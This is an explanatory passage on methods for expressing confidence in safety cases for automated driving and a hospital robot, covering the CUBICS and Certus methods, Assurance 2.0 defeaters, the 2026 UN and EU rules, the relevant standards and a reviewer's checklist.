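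Herd and colleagues first tested this method on 5,000 artificial cases in eight situations with known failure rates. The estimates approached the true rates and stayed less certain for rare situations. They then used a public dataset of driving images, in which a detector found 16,101 of 24,650 people, or 65%. In fog at dawn or dusk it found only 5 of 22, which gives a belief of 0.21, a disbelief of 0.71 and an uncertainty of 0.08. The overall detection rate does not show this poor performance in fog. The overall opinion had the same expected value as a simple pooled count, but about 21 times the uncertainty.

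They also moved some of the evidence from clear days into harder situations, to imitate wrong weather labels. They conclude that such mistakes blur the differences between situations but do not produce overconfident results. However, their formulas suggest that even a small labelling error can produce overconfidence. If 1% of the people in clear daytime images, about 42, were mislabelled as being in fog at dawn or dusk, the expected detection rate for that situation would rise from 0.25 to 0.51, and the uncertainty would fall from 0.08 to 0.03.

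CUBICS can include expert judgement, because an engineer can set the starting opinion for each situation. But the tests started with almost complete uncertainty and used no expert opinions, so they support the method only as a way to organise test data. Herd and colleagues also acknowledge that old observations never lose weight, even if the detector's performance has changed, and that the overall opinion leaves out any situation nobody thought to define.

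*Certus* (Diemert and Weber, 2025) lets people express confidence in words. Each word stands for a fuzzy set, a range with soft edges. In the paper's illustration, "high" fully includes values from 0.6 to 0.8 and partly includes values up to 0.1 below or above that range. Whoever writes the safety case then writes rules for combining the words. In an example about a car's adaptive cruise control, one rule limits the confidence that inspecting the source code can justify to "high", however good the inspection is. A reviewer can read and disagree with that rule much more easily than with a formula inside a program.

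They tested Certus on this one example and compared the result with 0.39, the result of an earlier numerical method. They consider the two consistent, although 0.39 may be slightly low. For the comparison, they had to turn the earlier numbers into words, and 0.6 became "medium", although it would count fully as "high" in their illustration. A result in words can therefore depend on definitions that the reader doesn't see.

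The rules for combining confidence ratings also need checking. Certus has a built-in rule that scores the ratings from 0 for "zero" to 6 for "certain" and averages the scores. If confidence in the simulator is "very high" and confidence in the hazard list is "very low", the average is "medium". For a claim that needs both, the safety case's author should use the lower of the two.

### Objections to confidence figures

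Diemert and Weber list several reasons why engineers rarely use numerical confidence methods. Nobody knows whether a confidence of 0.93 is enough, or why 0.92 would not be. Readers may also take 0.93 to mean a 7% chance that the system will fail. The hospital could easily misread a number in a similar way. In subjective logic, 400 clean crossings give a belief of 0.995, which looks like near certainty that the robot is safe but is only about the next crossing. With the usual settings, the method is equivalent to the uniform prior described earlier, under which the same crossings give only 0.33 confidence in the maker's claim that the long-run rate is below 1 in 1,000.

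The methods also take a lot of work. According to Diemert and Weber, one Dempster–Shafer method requires four numbers for each piece of evidence and at least three for each step of the argument. A safety case with 100 pieces of evidence and 50 steps would need at least 550 numbers, and few experts could justify all of them.

The overall confidence in a safety claim can depend on how the author divides the argument. A reviewer might give the claim as a whole a confidence of 0.95. If the author splits it into ten independent parts and the reviewer gives each one 0.95, which feels like the same degree of confidence, the overall figure falls to 0.60. The reviewer would have to give each part about 0.995 to keep the overall figure at 0.95, and few people can tell 0.95 from 0.995 by introspection.

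For hospitals, the worst problem with these methods is probably that they give more weight to overconfident experts. Suppose the detector engineer assigns 0.99 to the simulator being good enough and 0.01 to "don't know", while the nurse assigns 0.9 to its being inadequate and 0.1 to "don't know". Dempster's rule and the addition of cases both give 0.91 to the simulator being good enough. The engineer's opinion outweighs the nurse's because he admitted less doubt, although he was by far the worst calibrated of the five on the seed questions. In subjective logic his opinion is equivalent to 198 favourable cases and none against, and asking him to name some of those cases would be a good test of it.

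In their 2017 review, *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Holloway found that researchers usually supported a method with an example in which it gave a plausible answer. They also showed that the methods could give implausible answers. Diemert and Weber cite the review to support their point that the methods lack case studies and controlled experiments showing that their results can be trusted.

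Methods that produce confidence figures can be useful even to readers who do not accept the final number. Certus makes the combining rules visible, and CUBICS shows that a figure based on test counts can reveal a gap that an overall average hides. But neither paper answers Graydon and Holloway's main complaint. Certus's inventors tried it on one example, and the tests of CUBICS did not examine whether its figures lead reviewers to better decisions. For now, it seems reasonable to use such figures to find the weakest parts of an argument, but not as a threshold for accepting it.

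### Searching for reasons the claim could be wrong

Bloomfield and Rushby's Assurance 2.0 approach relies less on a final number. In *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (2023), they argue that no single measurement can capture confidence in a safety case. They allow probabilities, but also ask the people writing the case to search for defeaters, which are reasons that would undermine a claim if true. The writers record each defeater and how they resolved it. If they cannot resolve one, they must say so and explain why the remaining risk is acceptable.

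For the hospital robot, one defeater is that the simulator contains no drip stands. The assessors can resolve it by adding them, repeating the runs and staging some real encounters. Another is that two sensors might miss the same motionless person, and the assessors can stage that situation too. A third is that patients may behave differently once they are used to the robot. No test before release can settle that, so the safety case has to include the hospital's plan for dealing with it.

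The nurse's estimate also belongs on this list. Her middle value was twice the maker's limit, but in the pooled distribution her warning only makes the upper tail a little heavier. If the safety case records her warning as a defeater, with her reasons, someone has to answer it.

The approach depends on people who want to find problems. The maker usually writes the safety case and has an incentive to stop looking early, so the hospital should ask somebody outside the company to add defeaters before it reads the maker's replies. A long list of resolved defeaters does not prove that the robot is safe, because whoever wrote the case may have chosen easy ones.

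### What rules and standards ask for in 2026

The most important recent change is the first set of global rules for fully automated driving, which a United Nations forum adopted on 24 June 2026 (The Korea Herald, *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*). The forum put the same requirements into two international agreements. Countries in the first recognise one another's approvals. The United States, Canada and China voted to add the rules to the second, which doesn't provide for that recognition. GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that tracks vehicle regulation, lists the rules as UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26. A forum official expects them to take effect in January 2027.

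The rules leave a great deal to judgement. According to a GlobalAutoRegs session report, the drafts rely more on the safety case, the maker's safety management and monitoring in service than on strict tests with pass marks. Makers must have their safety management audited. They must also show that their virtual test tools meet strict credibility criteria (UN News, 2026). Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's summary of the March draft, says that authorities may demand demonstrations, audits or more tests if they doubt the evidence.

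Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* quotes the regulation's paragraphs on testing. Assessors must judge whether the tests are suitable in terms of "coverage, consistency, and relevance", and whether simulation, track and road tests together support the safety case. The maker must choose and explain a measure of coverage and a target. The quoted paragraphs give no number for "reasonable coverage", so someone still has to decide what is reasonable. Foretellix, which sells software for measuring coverage, also says that miles driven are not evidence under the regulation. This claim goes further than the quoted paragraphs, which include real-world testing as one of the three kinds of evidence.

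Officials are still working out how to apply all this. According to GlobalAutoRegs, they discussed a revised guidance document in September 2026. An earlier draft listed there covers audit criteria, simulator credibility and indicators for monitoring safety after release.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), whose current version dates from March 2026, sets the European Union's rules for approving fully automated vehicles. According to an amendment on EUR-Lex, approval authorities or their technical services assess the system, so the maker cannot approve its own safety case.

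Voluntary standards provide more detail on the method. *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (2026) describes how these standards fit together.

| Standard | What it covers | Where judgement matters most |
|---|---|---|
| UL 4600, first published in 2020 | A safety case for the vehicle, its infrastructure and the maker's processes | Whether the argument and evidence support each claim |
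| ISO 21448, published in 2022 | Harm from a system that works as designed but is not good enough for the situation | Which conditions could trigger such harm |
| ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024 | Artificial intelligence in road vehicles | Whether the training and test data represent actual use |
| ISO/TS 5083, published in 2025 | Design and validation of automated driving | How much risk is acceptable |

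According to Diemert and Weber, ISO/PAS 8800 makes an argument of this kind central to the assurance process. It also lists nine properties that safety-related data should have, including completeness, representativeness and independence between data sets. A proposal listed by GlobalAutoRegs would use these properties as a common check and have manufacturers re-examine the safety argument whenever the data in service drift from the data used to develop the model.

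These road rules don't apply to a robot in a hospital corridor. ISO 10218, revised in 2025, covers industrial robots, and ISO 13482, first published in 2014, covers personal care robots. Both start with a risk assessment, in which people list the hazards and judge how serious they are, so the earlier advice on questioning experts applies. As adopted in 2023, the EU's Machinery Regulation applies from January 2027 and requires an outside body to assess safety functions whose behaviour evolves through machine learning. It is debatable whether this includes a detector that the maker trains once and then freezes, so a hospital buying a robot should ask the maker for its answer in writing.

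### A reviewer's checklist

A reviewer should be able to answer the following questions from the hospital robot's safety case alone.

1. Who were the experts, and what did they have to gain or lose? The file should give each person's role, employer and relevant experience. One of the hospital's five works for the maker.
2. What had they seen before they answered? The detector engineer knew the results of the 400 crossings, so the assessors may have counted them twice.
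3. What exactly did each expert say? The reviewer needs the wording of the question and everybody's first and final values, with their reasons for any change. A pooled curve is not enough.
4. How well did they score, and who disagreed? The file should contain the seed questions, the true answers and the scores. It should also contain the nurse's objection and the reply to it.
5. Did the assessors fix the weights before they saw the results? Dated records should show when they chose the experts' weights, the discount for simulation and the pass mark. Scanlon and colleagues recommend similar precautions for crash statistics: publish the benchmark in advance, justify the period that the report covers, and give independent researchers access to the data.
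6. How far does the verdict move if the weights change? Before the crossings, the panel gives the claim a 50% chance of being true. Leaving out any one expert moves this to somewhere between 43% and 54%, so no single person decides the result. Using the detector engineer's answer alone would raise it to at least 95%, and the robot would pass without a single trial. The reviewer should also see the simulation discount at which the verdict changes.
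7. Which field data would make the hospital revise the safety case? "We will monitor performance" is too vague. The file should name a measurement, a limit and the person who has to act.

Contacts are too rare to give much warning that the estimate is wrong, although even one should lead to an investigation. Close passes are more useful. The corrected estimate for visiting hours was 13%, or about 26 close passes in 200 crossings. If the hospital set a limit of 36 in 200, it would reach that limit only about 3% of the time at a true rate of 13%, but almost 80% of the time if the rate had risen to 20%. The 13% was uncertain by nearly 6 points, so reaching the limit would show that the estimate needs another look, whether or not the robot had become worse. The hospital should set similar limits for the assumptions behind the estimate. If the cameras start to show a drip stand in the way on 1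 crossing in 10, twice the porter's figure, the assessors should repeat the calculation without waiting for an injury.
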